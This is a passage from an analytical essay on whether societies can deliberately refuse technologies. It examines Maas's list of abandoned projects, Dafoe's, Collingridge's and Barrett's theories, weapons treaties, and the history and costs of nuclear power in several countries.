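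Investors have begun to test this doubt for geoengineering. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up Stardust has raised $75 million and wants to sell reflective particles to governments. In September 2026 the Argentine newspaper La Capital reported, in *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*, that the company had done only laboratory tests and put the cost of its scheme at about $10 billion a year. Its investors evidently think that a private firm could capture some of the value, but they have bet less than one percent of one year's cost, which suggests that the temptation is real but still modest. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate.

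### Maas's longer list

Matthijs Maas, who studied the governance of AI at Cambridge, has listed about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or dropped. That is four times Kelly's total, mainly because Kelly counted only official bans. Maas gave the figure in comments on an online forum, where he said that many of the cases need much further analysis. He drew on the list for *Paths Untaken* (2022), a short essay on Verfassungsblog that separates delays from deliberate abandonment.

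He gives six reasons for long delays. Some inventions were easy, but nobody thought of them. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up the loom, appeared in 1733. Confusion about the law delayed others. Inventors and investors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. His remaining reasons are local taste, government policy, bureaucratic infighting, and earlier choices that drew money and attention elsewhere. Of the six, only government policy, which he illustrates with the Tokugawa restrictions on guns, necessarily involves a decision against the technology.

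The abandoned projects are closer to refusals. States started or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons, known as "death dust". Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to carry radio signals, is a less clear example. Maas lists it as abandoned, but the United States launched the needles in 1963 and used them to send messages. Communications satellites soon did the job better.

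Maas admits motives are hard to establish. In some of his cases, the people in charge thought the technology wouldn't work or would cost too much. In others, they disagreed with each other. He says that in "a few cases" they seem to have acted on real concern about risks, treaties, their country's reputation or public pressure. This claim is much smaller, and more believable, than the one suggested by the figure of 160.

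Maas writes that early electric cars held as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader of the essay found this deeply implausible, because batteries could not compete with petrol engines until the recent advances in lithium-ion cells. Another reader answered that culture and engineering are hard to separate, since more buyers would have brought more investment in batteries. The first reader's argument is stronger, because buyers who want to tour the country have a practical reason to prefer the car that goes further, and taste explains little of the decline that range doesn't already explain. Even on Maas's account, buyers were choosing between two kinds of car, and nobody had decided that electric ones were harmful.

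### Restraint without a denominator

Maas argues that his survey probably undercounts restraint, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than unbuilt projects. When historians find such a project, they may assume it could never have worked, because otherwise a state would have raced to build it. Maas concludes that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would expect if states simply followed their interests.

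The first part of this is surely right. But lost records also hide many bad ideas, and an engineer who dropped a hopeless design was not exercising restraint. Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it was. Korzekwa notes that governments will do things that most people consider unethical if they think they can get away with it, and his best example is secret Soviet research on biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so someone listing refusals in 1980 would probably have counted this as one.

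A list of refusals, such as Kelly's list of bans, can't show how often refusal works, even if it is complete, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Maas in effect argues that successful refusals are also less likely than failed attempts to leave a record. If one success in ten leaves a record and nine failures in ten do, people who succeeded half the time would appear to have failed nine times for every success. The bias could be that large, but nobody can correct for it using these lists, because they contain no failures. For example, they would omit the international declaration of 1899 that banned shells that spread poison gas, because armies fired such shells throughout much of the First World War.

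One good case is enough to show that restraint happens, and the biologists who suspended their own DNA experiments are one, since they gave up work they wanted to do. Geoengineering comes close to refuting the inevitability claim, but it is unclear who would have profited from it.

The lack of failed cases also limits what AI Impacts can learn about its own question of when concern for others can overcome a large incentive. Heninger finds that climate scientists' disapproval held back research on geoengineering. To judge how much such disapproval matters in general, he would have to compare this case with ones in which scientists objected and lost. In 1945, for example, a group of physicists in Chicago urged the American government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning, and the government used it anyway.

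## The view that control depends on competition, substitutes and timing

The biologists who suspended their DNA experiments got their way, but the physicists who objected to bombing Japan did not. A useful theory would predict such differences from facts about the technology and the people who want it. Three scholars offer parts of such a theory. The political scientist Allan Dafoe looks at how hard rivals compete, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, looked at how early people act, and the economist Scott Barrett looks at what each country gains or loses by joining a treaty.

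### Competition

Dafoe started from a conflict between two ways of studying technology. Researchers who study one invention closely find people arguing, making choices and hitting dead ends, and conclude that people shape technology. Those who study centuries find steady trends, such as faster transport and growing energy use, and conclude that nobody was in charge. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe compares the dispute to a science of waves in which some scientists study wind and others throw rocks into the water. Another notices that the water rises when the Moon is overhead, but can't say why. The others would be wrong to dismiss him, though he still needs to find the mechanism.

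Dafoe explains the long trends by competition for wealth and military power. People can choose freely on a small scale, but any way of life needs resources. A group that uses a new technology to become richer or stronger puts pressure on its neighbours, who then have to adopt it or fall behind. Dafoe argues that "military–economic competition" forces people through the door that, according to critics of determinism, technology merely opens. On this account, people have wide choice only where rivals are weak or distant, or where the technology gives little advantage.

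The historian Alex Roland uses the same door metaphor to argue nearly the opposite. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), Roland thinks that people decide twice, when they invent a weapon and again when they use it, so even military technologies are not inevitable. The two views are compatible, since a general who buys machine guns because the enemy has them is making a decision, but has little room to choose differently.

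Dafoe's main example is Tokugawa Japan. He overstates the controls when he says that the shogunate paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the craft was forgotten. But his argument depends only on Japan being able to fall behind safely until a stronger power came near, as the Americans did in 1853. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that the sea had protected Japan, and that a state on the Asian steppes would have had far less freedom.

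A second example is less convincing. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity, which came from small local power stations because the British preferred local control. Dafoe says this arrangement lasted until the Second World War, when it became too expensive and Britain moved towards a national grid. But in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the grid, so the war can't explain the decision, although the cost pressure was real.

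Dafoe thinks that because wars are rare, competition works mostly through people who imagine losing. He compares them to engineers who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aircraft. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a government that buys a weapon out of fear may leave similar records to one that buys it for glory, as Dafoe more or less concedes. He also says military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. If he is right on both counts, governments should now have more freedom to refuse a technology than the Tokugawa's successors had.

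### Timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge described a different obstacle, the dilemma of control. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*), and by the time people see the need, change is expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but cars were very hard to change.

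Knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because many of them appear only after it is in wide use, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains. Control becomes difficult because other things develop around the technology and depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment. Changing the car, for example, also means dealing with roads, refineries and suburbs.

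Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners who fear shortages more than surpluses build for a generous forecast of demand, consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast comes true. This growth results from a planning rule that governments can change, though to an outsider it could look like a technology growing by its own logic.

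The philosopher Marvin Croy objected that following this advice also requires prediction. If nobody in 1908 could predict air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring or correcting it either, so a developer told to pick the most correctable design wouldn't know which one that was or how much extra to pay for it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of an electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. He would include some correctable designs among those under development, but wouldn't require every design to be correctable.

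Croy is right, and the difficulty of late control, the other half of the dilemma, is also a matter of degree. Replacing one fluid in refrigerators is a far smaller job than replacing the road system, even if refrigerators and roads are equally widespread. A substitute that fits existing equipment can make late control fairly cheap.

Collingridge's account also overlaps with Dafoe's. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge thought competition between firms or countries could itself block a change of course, because rivals all work on improving the same design and stop looking at alternatives.

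### Treaties

Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) is about countries that would all gain from restraint but would each prefer to leave it to the others. Because no world government can make them keep a promise, Barrett argues that a treaty has to enforce itself by making countries better off if they join and comply than if they stay out. Usually it does this by letting members penalise outsiders.

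Suppose ten countries use a chemical that harms all of them. Giving it up costs a country 6, and each country that does so brings a benefit of 1 to every one of the ten, itself included. If all ten give it up, each gets 10 − 6 = 4, compared with 0 if none do. But a country that gives it up alone gets 1 − 6 = −5. Whatever the others do, each country is better off by 5 if it keeps using the chemical, and it still benefits from any restraint by the others, so a treaty that only requires restraint will attract no members.

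Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each broken trade link costs 1 to the country at either end.

| Other countries in the treaty | Join, no trade penalty | Stay out, no trade penalty | Join, with trade penalty | Stay out, with trade penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

With the penalty, a country gains by joining once eight others have joined and loses by joining when fewer than seven have, so no country wants to go first. The usual solution is a clause saying that the treaty binds no one until enough countries have ratified it. If the required number is nine, a country risks nothing by signing, because the treaty either has no effect or leaves it with at least 2.

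The members must also be willing to carry out their threat to stop trading. Nine members facing a single outsider get a payoff of 3 each if they keep trading with it and 2 each if they stop. They will stop only if they expect the outsider to give in, which would give them 4 each. Barrett's example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, which restricted trade with countries outside it.

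A cheap substitute makes joining much more attractive. If it cuts the cost of giving up the chemical from 6 to 2, a country gains by joining once six others have joined, and if the cost falls below 1, the country would give up the chemical even if no others did. A weapon makes joining less attractive. Suppose a country that keeps the weapon can extract 2 from each country that has given it up. With nine others in the treaty, the last country would get 4 by joining and 18 by staying out, so cutting off its trade would not be nearly enough to make it join.

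### Nuclear weapons

Most states able to build nuclear weapons do not have them, so military advantage is not irresistible. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them now, more than eighty years after the first test. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that states started or considered, including the ones that went ahead, which most lists of refusals leave out. Subtracting the nine leaves 22 to 29, or roughly three quarters, that ended without a lasting arsenal, although some of these never got beyond discussion.

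States gave up nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons, and some had little choice. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors dismantled its programme. South Korea and Taiwan stopped secret work under pressure from the United States, which protected them. Sweden, which had no such formal guarantee, studied building a bomb for years and dropped the idea in the 1960s. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990, as the war in neighbouring Angola was winding down and the white government prepared to give up power.

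Most of this fits Dafoe's account. States tended to renounce the bomb when a threat receded or an ally's bombs covered them, while Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which built it, each feared an enemy. Allies under American protection still relied on nuclear deterrence, though not their own. But it is easy to make the account fit in hindsight, because a historian could call the threat to nearly any state serious or mild. The difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium also limited the number of nuclear states, independently of any restraint.

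The attempts at international control are a better test, because they involved the same weapon and the same rivals at different times. Collingridge's dilemma can't explain why the early attempts failed. Physicists saw soon after the discovery of fission in 1938 that a bomb might be possible, and Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their results secret. According to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, many members of the elite regarded the technology after 1945 as a threat to human existence, although they were unsure of its wider effects. So people knew about the main harm early, when only one country had the bomb and no civil industry depended on the technology.

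In 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the raw materials for bombs and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. This proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviews explanations for the failure in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). According to one study she covers, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to the same study, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

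Barrett's reasoning explains this well. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its own programme while the Americans kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb. The 1968 treaty let the superpowers keep their weapons and gave countries without them some assurance that their neighbours would not build any. It has still not stopped the most determined states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite heavy penalties. The worldwide result is a limit on which states have nuclear weapons.

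### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing or stockpiling these weapons, but it created no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

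In terms of the payoff example, the convention's members couldn't penalise a cheat they couldn't identify, so the Soviet government gave up very little by signing. This is strong evidence against relying on a treaty without verification. It is weaker evidence that states can't resist a military technology, because the United States had the same kind of weapon available and made the opposite choice. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, in the middle of the Cold War and before any treaty required it.

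The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme even though it, like the United States, had nuclear weapons. This weakens one possible defence of Dafoe's account, that the United States gave up little because it had nuclear weapons and its planners doubted that germs would be of much use in battle. Beliefs probably explain part of the difference between the two countries. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon when he said he was ending the American programme. If so, the Soviet programme was a response to an American one that no longer existed, and reliable inspections might have weakened the case for it. Competition pushed the Soviet Union towards biological weapons, but how strongly depended on what each side could find out about the other.

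### What each account predicts

The three accounts give different reasons for expecting a civil technology with a cheap substitute to be easier to control than a weapon.

| Account | Civil technology with a cheap substitute | Technology that confers military advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe | Countries can give it up, because they lose little wealth or power to rivals | Refusals last only while rivals are weak, distant or held off by an ally |
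| Collingridge | Late control works if the substitute fits existing equipment | Rivals commit themselves to one path early, and correcting a mistake is slow |
| Barrett | A treaty holds with modest penalties | A treaty holds only if members can detect cheating and each gains from the others' restraint |

They disagree more about a civil technology that is costly to replace. Dafoe would expect a country that refuses it to come under economic pressure, especially if it exports goods that the technology makes cheaper. Barrett would first ask who suffers the harm. If it falls mainly on the country that uses the technology, as noise does, the country gets the whole benefit of its own ban and needs no treaty. Collingridge would ask when the ban began, because a ban costs much less before companies have bought the machines. A trading country that kept up a costly ban for decades, while its competitors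 used the technology freely, would be a serious problem for Dafoe's account.

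## Nuclear power: was it stopped by politics or by cost?

Italy has run no nuclear power plants since 1990, although it trades freely with France, which gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Other countries have closed their reactors or never started them, and many more have stopped ordering new ones. These halts look alike in the statistics, but a country may stop because its people object or because reactors cost too much.

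Nuclear fuel is cheap, and most of the cost of a nuclear power station is construction. Heninger's case study for AI Impacts cites an estimate by the bank Lazard that an existing American plant can keep running for $29 per megawatt-hour, while electricity from a new one costs at least $129. High construction costs can explain why nobody orders a new plant, but not why a country would close one that it has already paid for and that doesn't need expensive repairs. Such closures are the best place to look for deliberate refusals of the technology.

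### Plants that people had already paid for

Austria finished its only nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in the 1970s. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant and put it to a referendum in November 1978. Voters rejected it by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month, and the plant never ran. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents may have voted against him rather than against the reactor. But a vote that close could easily have gone the other way, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology determined the result.

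Italy had four working nuclear plants when a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986. In a referendum the next year, 70 to 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three technical questions. None was about closing the plants, and one was about the government's power to overrule local authorities on where to build. Politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy had shut all four plants by 1990. In 2008 Italians elected a government that planned new reactors. In June 2011, three months after an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, 94 percent of voters rejected the plan.

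The 2008 government, which wanted to build reactors, said that giving up nuclear power had cost Italy more than €50 billion, so the figure is probably on the high side. Over the 21 years since the 1987 vote, that is about €2.4 billion a year, or roughly 0.15 percent of Italy's economic output in 2008. Italy's long refusal is awkward for Dafoe's account of economic competition, but a loss of that size creates little pressure, and Italians could buy French electricity. A refusal that cost a country five or ten percent of its income would be a much harder test of whether it could hold out.

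Germany closed far more capacity than Italy. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that governed from 1998 to 2005 decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. Angela Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives, but after Fukushima she reversed course and promised to close them all by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, slightly late because Germany had lost much of its gas supply after Russia invaded Ukraine.

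Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records of power plant operations and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors closed after 2011 had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers put the social cost of the closures at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They say policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

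Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, well above the top of the range they later published, and estimated more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. Heninger uses the 1,100 deaths, along with $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage. Subtracting those two sums from $12 billion leaves $8.6 billion for the deaths, or nearly $8 million each. Valuing a life at half that would cut the total by more than a third. The total therefore depends heavily on a moral judgement about the value of a life, and the 1,100 deaths should be quoted with the older total. In both versions, the closures cost more than they saved. Heninger puts the benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, at only $0.2 billion a year.

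Cost does not explain Germany's decision to close its reactors, whether or not the decision was wise. The Germans accepted higher electricity prices and dirtier air to get rid of them. Most of the harm was in shortened lives, which exporting companies don't have to pay for, so the closures are also a weak test of Dafoe's theory.

### The American halt

No American law ended nuclear construction. Reactors still produce about 20 percent of the country's electricity, but Heninger finds that only two begun after 1978 have been completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. He calls this almost "a de facto moratorium".

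In his account, protesters won locally but never nationally. They stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. The movement they started grew into national organisations, but these could not get Congress to abandon nuclear power, even after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor core partly melted. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety agency, kept tightening its rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger doesn't know whether activists intended this or whether the NRC just had no reason to care if anyone built new plants.

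Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants, so crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. A 1971 court decision on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced changes that affected 88 reactors at various stages. Pielke also reports that reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, and finished later, had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long.

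But the decline had begun before the accident. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) note in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40 percent of American cancellations came before it. According to an article on carbon taxes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, costs rose by 190 percent across the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. A government report described rising costs as early as March 1968, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, though some of the increases also affected coal plants.

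Costs rose too early for Three Mile Island to be the whole explanation, but regulation could still explain the rise, because the NRC and its predecessor were adding rules throughout the 1970s. The 1968 report is better evidence against blaming regulators, since it came before most of those rules.

### How a rule turns into a cost

A safety rule can raise the cost of building a nuclear plant directly, by requiring thicker walls or a second pump, or indirectly, by slowing the work. A company borrows to build and pays interest before the plant sells any electricity, so a delay costs money even if the builders use no more steel or labour.

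Take a plant that needs $3 billion of work. The company spends the same amount at the end of each year and pays interest on its borrowing until the plant opens. The total bill, in billions of dollars, is:

| Interest rate | Six years to build | Twelve years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.40 | 3.98 |
| 10 percent | 3.86 | 5.35 |

Suppose the company expected to build in six years at 5 percent interest, but new rules doubled the construction time and interest rates also doubled. The bill rises by $1.95 billion. The delay alone would have added $0.58 billion and the higher rate alone $0.46 billion. The other $0.91 billion, almost half the increase, arises only because both happened, so the calculation gives no reason to side with opponents of regulation who blame it on the rules over defenders who blame it on the lenders.

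In the United States, average construction time rose from seven years for nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s to more than twelve for those begun in the late 1970s, while lenders demanded higher interest, according to *Perspectives on nuclear power* by Weibezahn, Steigerwald and colleagues. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than power companies had forecast, so some no longer needed the plants they were struggling to finish.

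Public opinion and cost also affect each other. An accident frightens voters, regulators respond with new rules, and costs rise. A project that is late and over budget is easier for its opponents to stop.

### What the cost studies found

Most studies measure the "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if the builders could finish it in one night and pay no interest. This allows fair comparison between years with different interest rates, but it leaves out much of what delays add to the bill. At Vogtle, IFP expected financing to bring the final bill to nearly double the overnight cost.

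Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus assembled the largest set of overnight costs, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that promotes nuclear power and employed Lovering and Nordhaus, summarises their results in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. The three researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

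Koomey and colleagues object that the paper's graphs show costs rising in nearly every country from the 1970s onwards. The only clear exception is South Korea, whose figures came from the national nuclear utility and had no outside audit. They also think that comparing reactors without counting interest makes no economic sense. Both sides are partly right. If costs can fall in even one country, they don't have to rise, but one unaudited exception out of seven is weak evidence for telling a government that its next reactors will be cheap.

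In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to trace the causes of the rise in American construction costs. They divided the costs of a standard plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987, using the same reactor model for both years. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the rise. A 1988 government database lists many reasons for these costs, including new safety rules, designs that kept changing during construction, inflexible quality checks and low morale. According to interviews at several sites, construction workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, worked in crowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

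Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. They attributed another 30 percent to research and development, mostly a new design with a much thicker steel shell, and most of the rest to workers getting slower in ways that no rule had directly required.

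The 30 percent for interruptions probably understates the effect of regulation. The new design was partly meant to improve safety, and some of the low morale may have been a response to constant rule changes. But the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, and the causes of rising costs may differ elsewhere on the site. Pielke describes the 72 percent as if it were largely the cost of meeting new requirements, and calls the American increase a policy choice. Eash-Gates and colleagues are more cautious, saying the cause "cannot be easily attributed to any one source".

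### A history without Three Mile Island

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate how many reactors the United States would have if the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had never happened. They use synthetic control, which here means combining other countries into an artificial United States, weighted so that its nuclear construction follows the real American record before 1979. They treat any later gap as the effect of the accident. They find that the country could have had about 200 more reactors. They estimate that nuclear power could have replaced coal by 2002 and natural gas by 2010, and prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths.

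The method assumes that nothing else happened after 1979 to set the United States apart from the other countries. But Poberejsky and Gex concede that American companies were already cancelling orders, and the French state was building reactors whether or not a private company would have found them profitable. So the gap includes differences in who was paying. The accident may also have influenced the comparison countries.

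The estimate of 2.3 million deaths requires a further step that is much less believable. Poberejsky and Gex extrapolate from patents in nuclear physics and conclude that American reactors would have been about three times as powerful as they are. American reactors average about one gigawatt, and no reactor anywhere produces more than about 1.7, even in countries that never stopped building them. The estimate should therefore carry little weight.

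They have a good answer to the point about early cancellations. Companies cancelled only three reactors during construction before the accident, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a half-built plant loses far more money than cancelling one that exists only on paper. The accident, or the official response to it, probably turned a slowdown into a complete halt.

A later episode supports the cost explanation. In 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees and other subsidies for new reactors, and companies proposed more than 30. According to an autumn 2025 article from the Cato Institute, they soon dropped the projects in states where power stations compete to sell electricity, because the financial risk was too great. They dropped most of the others for fear that state regulators would not let them pass cost overruns on to customers. Only two projects went ahead, both in states that let the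 companies charge customers before the reactors were running. The builders of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017. The two new reactors at Vogtle, the other project, started in 2023 and 2024, six or seven years late and at more than twice the forecast cost.

The federal government wanted those reactors and helped pay for them, so political opposition can't be the main reason companies withdrew. It could still have contributed indirectly. Pielke cites a government report that attributes Vogtle's overruns partly to inexperienced workers, since hardly anyone had built a reactor for 30 years. The rules of the 1970s helped to cause that gap. But the same report also blames incomplete designs and faulty components, which nobody imposed on the builders.

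Most likely, cost stopped American construction and regulation caused a substantial part of that cost. Nobody has shown how large that part was. The United States would count as a country that refused nuclear power only if regulation caused nearly all of the increase in cost, and the evidence from before 1979 and after 2005 makes that unlikely.

### France and South Korea

France had little oil and responded to the 1973 oil crisis by ordering many reactors. Its government announced the programme, called the Messmer Plan after the prime minister, without a public or parliamentary debate. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than 10 percent in 1973 to more than 65 percent by 1990. One state utility bought a few standard designs repeatedly, and Pielke reports that it usually finished the reactors of its main early series in 65 to 90 months. France also had large protests,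 but its centralised government could overrule them more easily than local officials could elsewhere.

What France spent on its reactors is less certain than how fast it built them. Koomey and colleagues say that the French public auditor, whose figures Lovering used, left out €10 billion of construction-related costs and some of the interest. They put the total at €106 billion instead of €73 billion. Whichever figure is right, France got its reactors because the state was willing to pay for them.

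South Korea likewise had one state-owned company build and run its reactors. It chose a standard design in the 1980s and repeated it. By the company's own figures, the cost per kilowatt fell from about $3,500 for the first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, then rose slightly. Public opposition and a scandal over counterfeit parts later held back the country's plan to get 60 percent of its electricity from reactors, and the share stalled at about 30 percent.

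Standardisation alone doesn't explain the difference. Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the four standard designs that American companies built most and found that costs rose as each was repeated, with the first plant the cheapest in three of the four. American builders kept the same reactor but changed much of the rest of the plant, while regulations also changed. China may be a better comparison for South Korea. Liu (2025), in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, reports that Chinese costs fell sharply in the 2000s and then held steady as Chinese factories replaced foreign suppliers. Liu also reports that newer designs have pushed costs up again, and that repeating a design brings savings only for the first few units.

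*Same events, different trajectories*, by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, compares France, Britain, Germany and Italy, which all went through the oil crisis, Chernobyl and Fukushima. France and Britain kept their reactors, while Germany and Italy closed theirs. The paper attributes the difference to conditions in each country before the shocks, such as how strongly the state supported the industry. This explanation is a little too flexible, since almost any difference between two countries could count as a condition. But the comparison is strong evidence against the claim that societies can't steer technology, because four rich neighbours with the same technology and the same shocks had different outcomes.

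### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2023, Heninger listed Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan among the countries phasing out nuclear power. Governments in all three have since moved toward it, as have those of several countries that had long rejected it.

| Country | Step | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out law in May 2025 | A law |
| Taiwan | The legislature voted in May 2025 to let plants apply for up to 20 more years | A law, though any restart is still a plan |
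| Italy | The cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to allow new reactors | A plan |
| Switzerland | The government proposed in August 2025 to lift the ban on new plants | A plan |
| Denmark | The government said in May 2025 that it would study small modern reactors | A plan to study |
| United States | The president set a goal in May 2025 of quadrupling capacity by 2050 | A plan, with a few small projects under construction |

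None of the first five countries has a new reactor under construction. Belgium closed two more old reactors in the months after its parliament changed the law. Italy's bill would only authorise the government to write detailed rules, so nobody could apply to build a reactor as soon as Parliament passed it. In Taiwan's August 2025 referendum on reopening its last plant, about three quarters of voters were in favour, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Weibezahn and colleagues (2026) still list Denmark among the countries that prohibit nuclear power.

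In the United States, Kairos Power is building a small demonstration reactor in Tennessee that will not generate electricity, and TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped to found, broke ground on a plant in Wyoming in 2024. The owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, has been preparing to reopen it. These projects are tiny compared with the goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity, and many of the reactors announced after the 2005 subsidies were never built. Weibezahn and colleagues think new reactors will add little in most countries because wind, solar and storage are cheaper, though their result depends on their assumptions about construction and borrowing costs.

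Lifting a ban on nuclear power does not mean a country will build reactors. If it builds none for 20 years after the repeal, the ban may have mattered less than people thought, because cost would have prevented construction anyway. Italy and Switzerland could turn out to be examples.

### The five tests

The incentive to run finished plants was strong, but the incentive to build new ones in the United States was much weaker. Heninger estimates that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. If it replaced a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, the saving would be $16 billion a year. But he assumes that Americans could build reactors almost as cheaply as South Koreans, at about a quarter of the present American price, and he finds hardly any saving over natural gas. Most of the remaining benefit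 is cleaner air, which electricity companies are not paid for. It might prevent 2,000 deaths a year if reactors replaced gas and 20,000 if they replaced coal.

Austria, Italy and Germany rejected nuclear power deliberately, though fear sometimes left little time to weigh the decision. Merkel's government cancelled the extensions to the reactors' lives three days after Fukushima, as Poberejsky and Gex note, long before investigators had reported on the accident. The American halt fits Winner's idea of drift better. Regulators had a reason for each rule, but no one decided that the rules together should end construction.

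The extent of nuclear power's use does not contradict the inevitability claim. In 2024, 417 reactors were running in 31 countries, and they generated almost exactly as much electricity as the world's reactors had in 2006. China approved about ten new reactors a year between 2022 and 2025, while other countries were closing theirs. Individual countries rejected nuclear power, but a country that wanted reactors could still have them.

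Austria's ban has lasted 48 years and Italy has gone 36 years without a working plant, both longer than the life of the equipment that people rejected. Decisions against nuclear power were much less durable elsewhere. Taiwan's legislature, for example, changed the law four days before the last reactor closed.

Coal often replaced nuclear power. German coal plants ran more after the reactors closed, exposing people downwind to more air pollution. Austria built a power station at Dürnrohr, near Zwentendorf, to replace the reactor it had decided not to start, and the station burned coal until 2019.

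## Genetically modified crops: does refusal in one region count?

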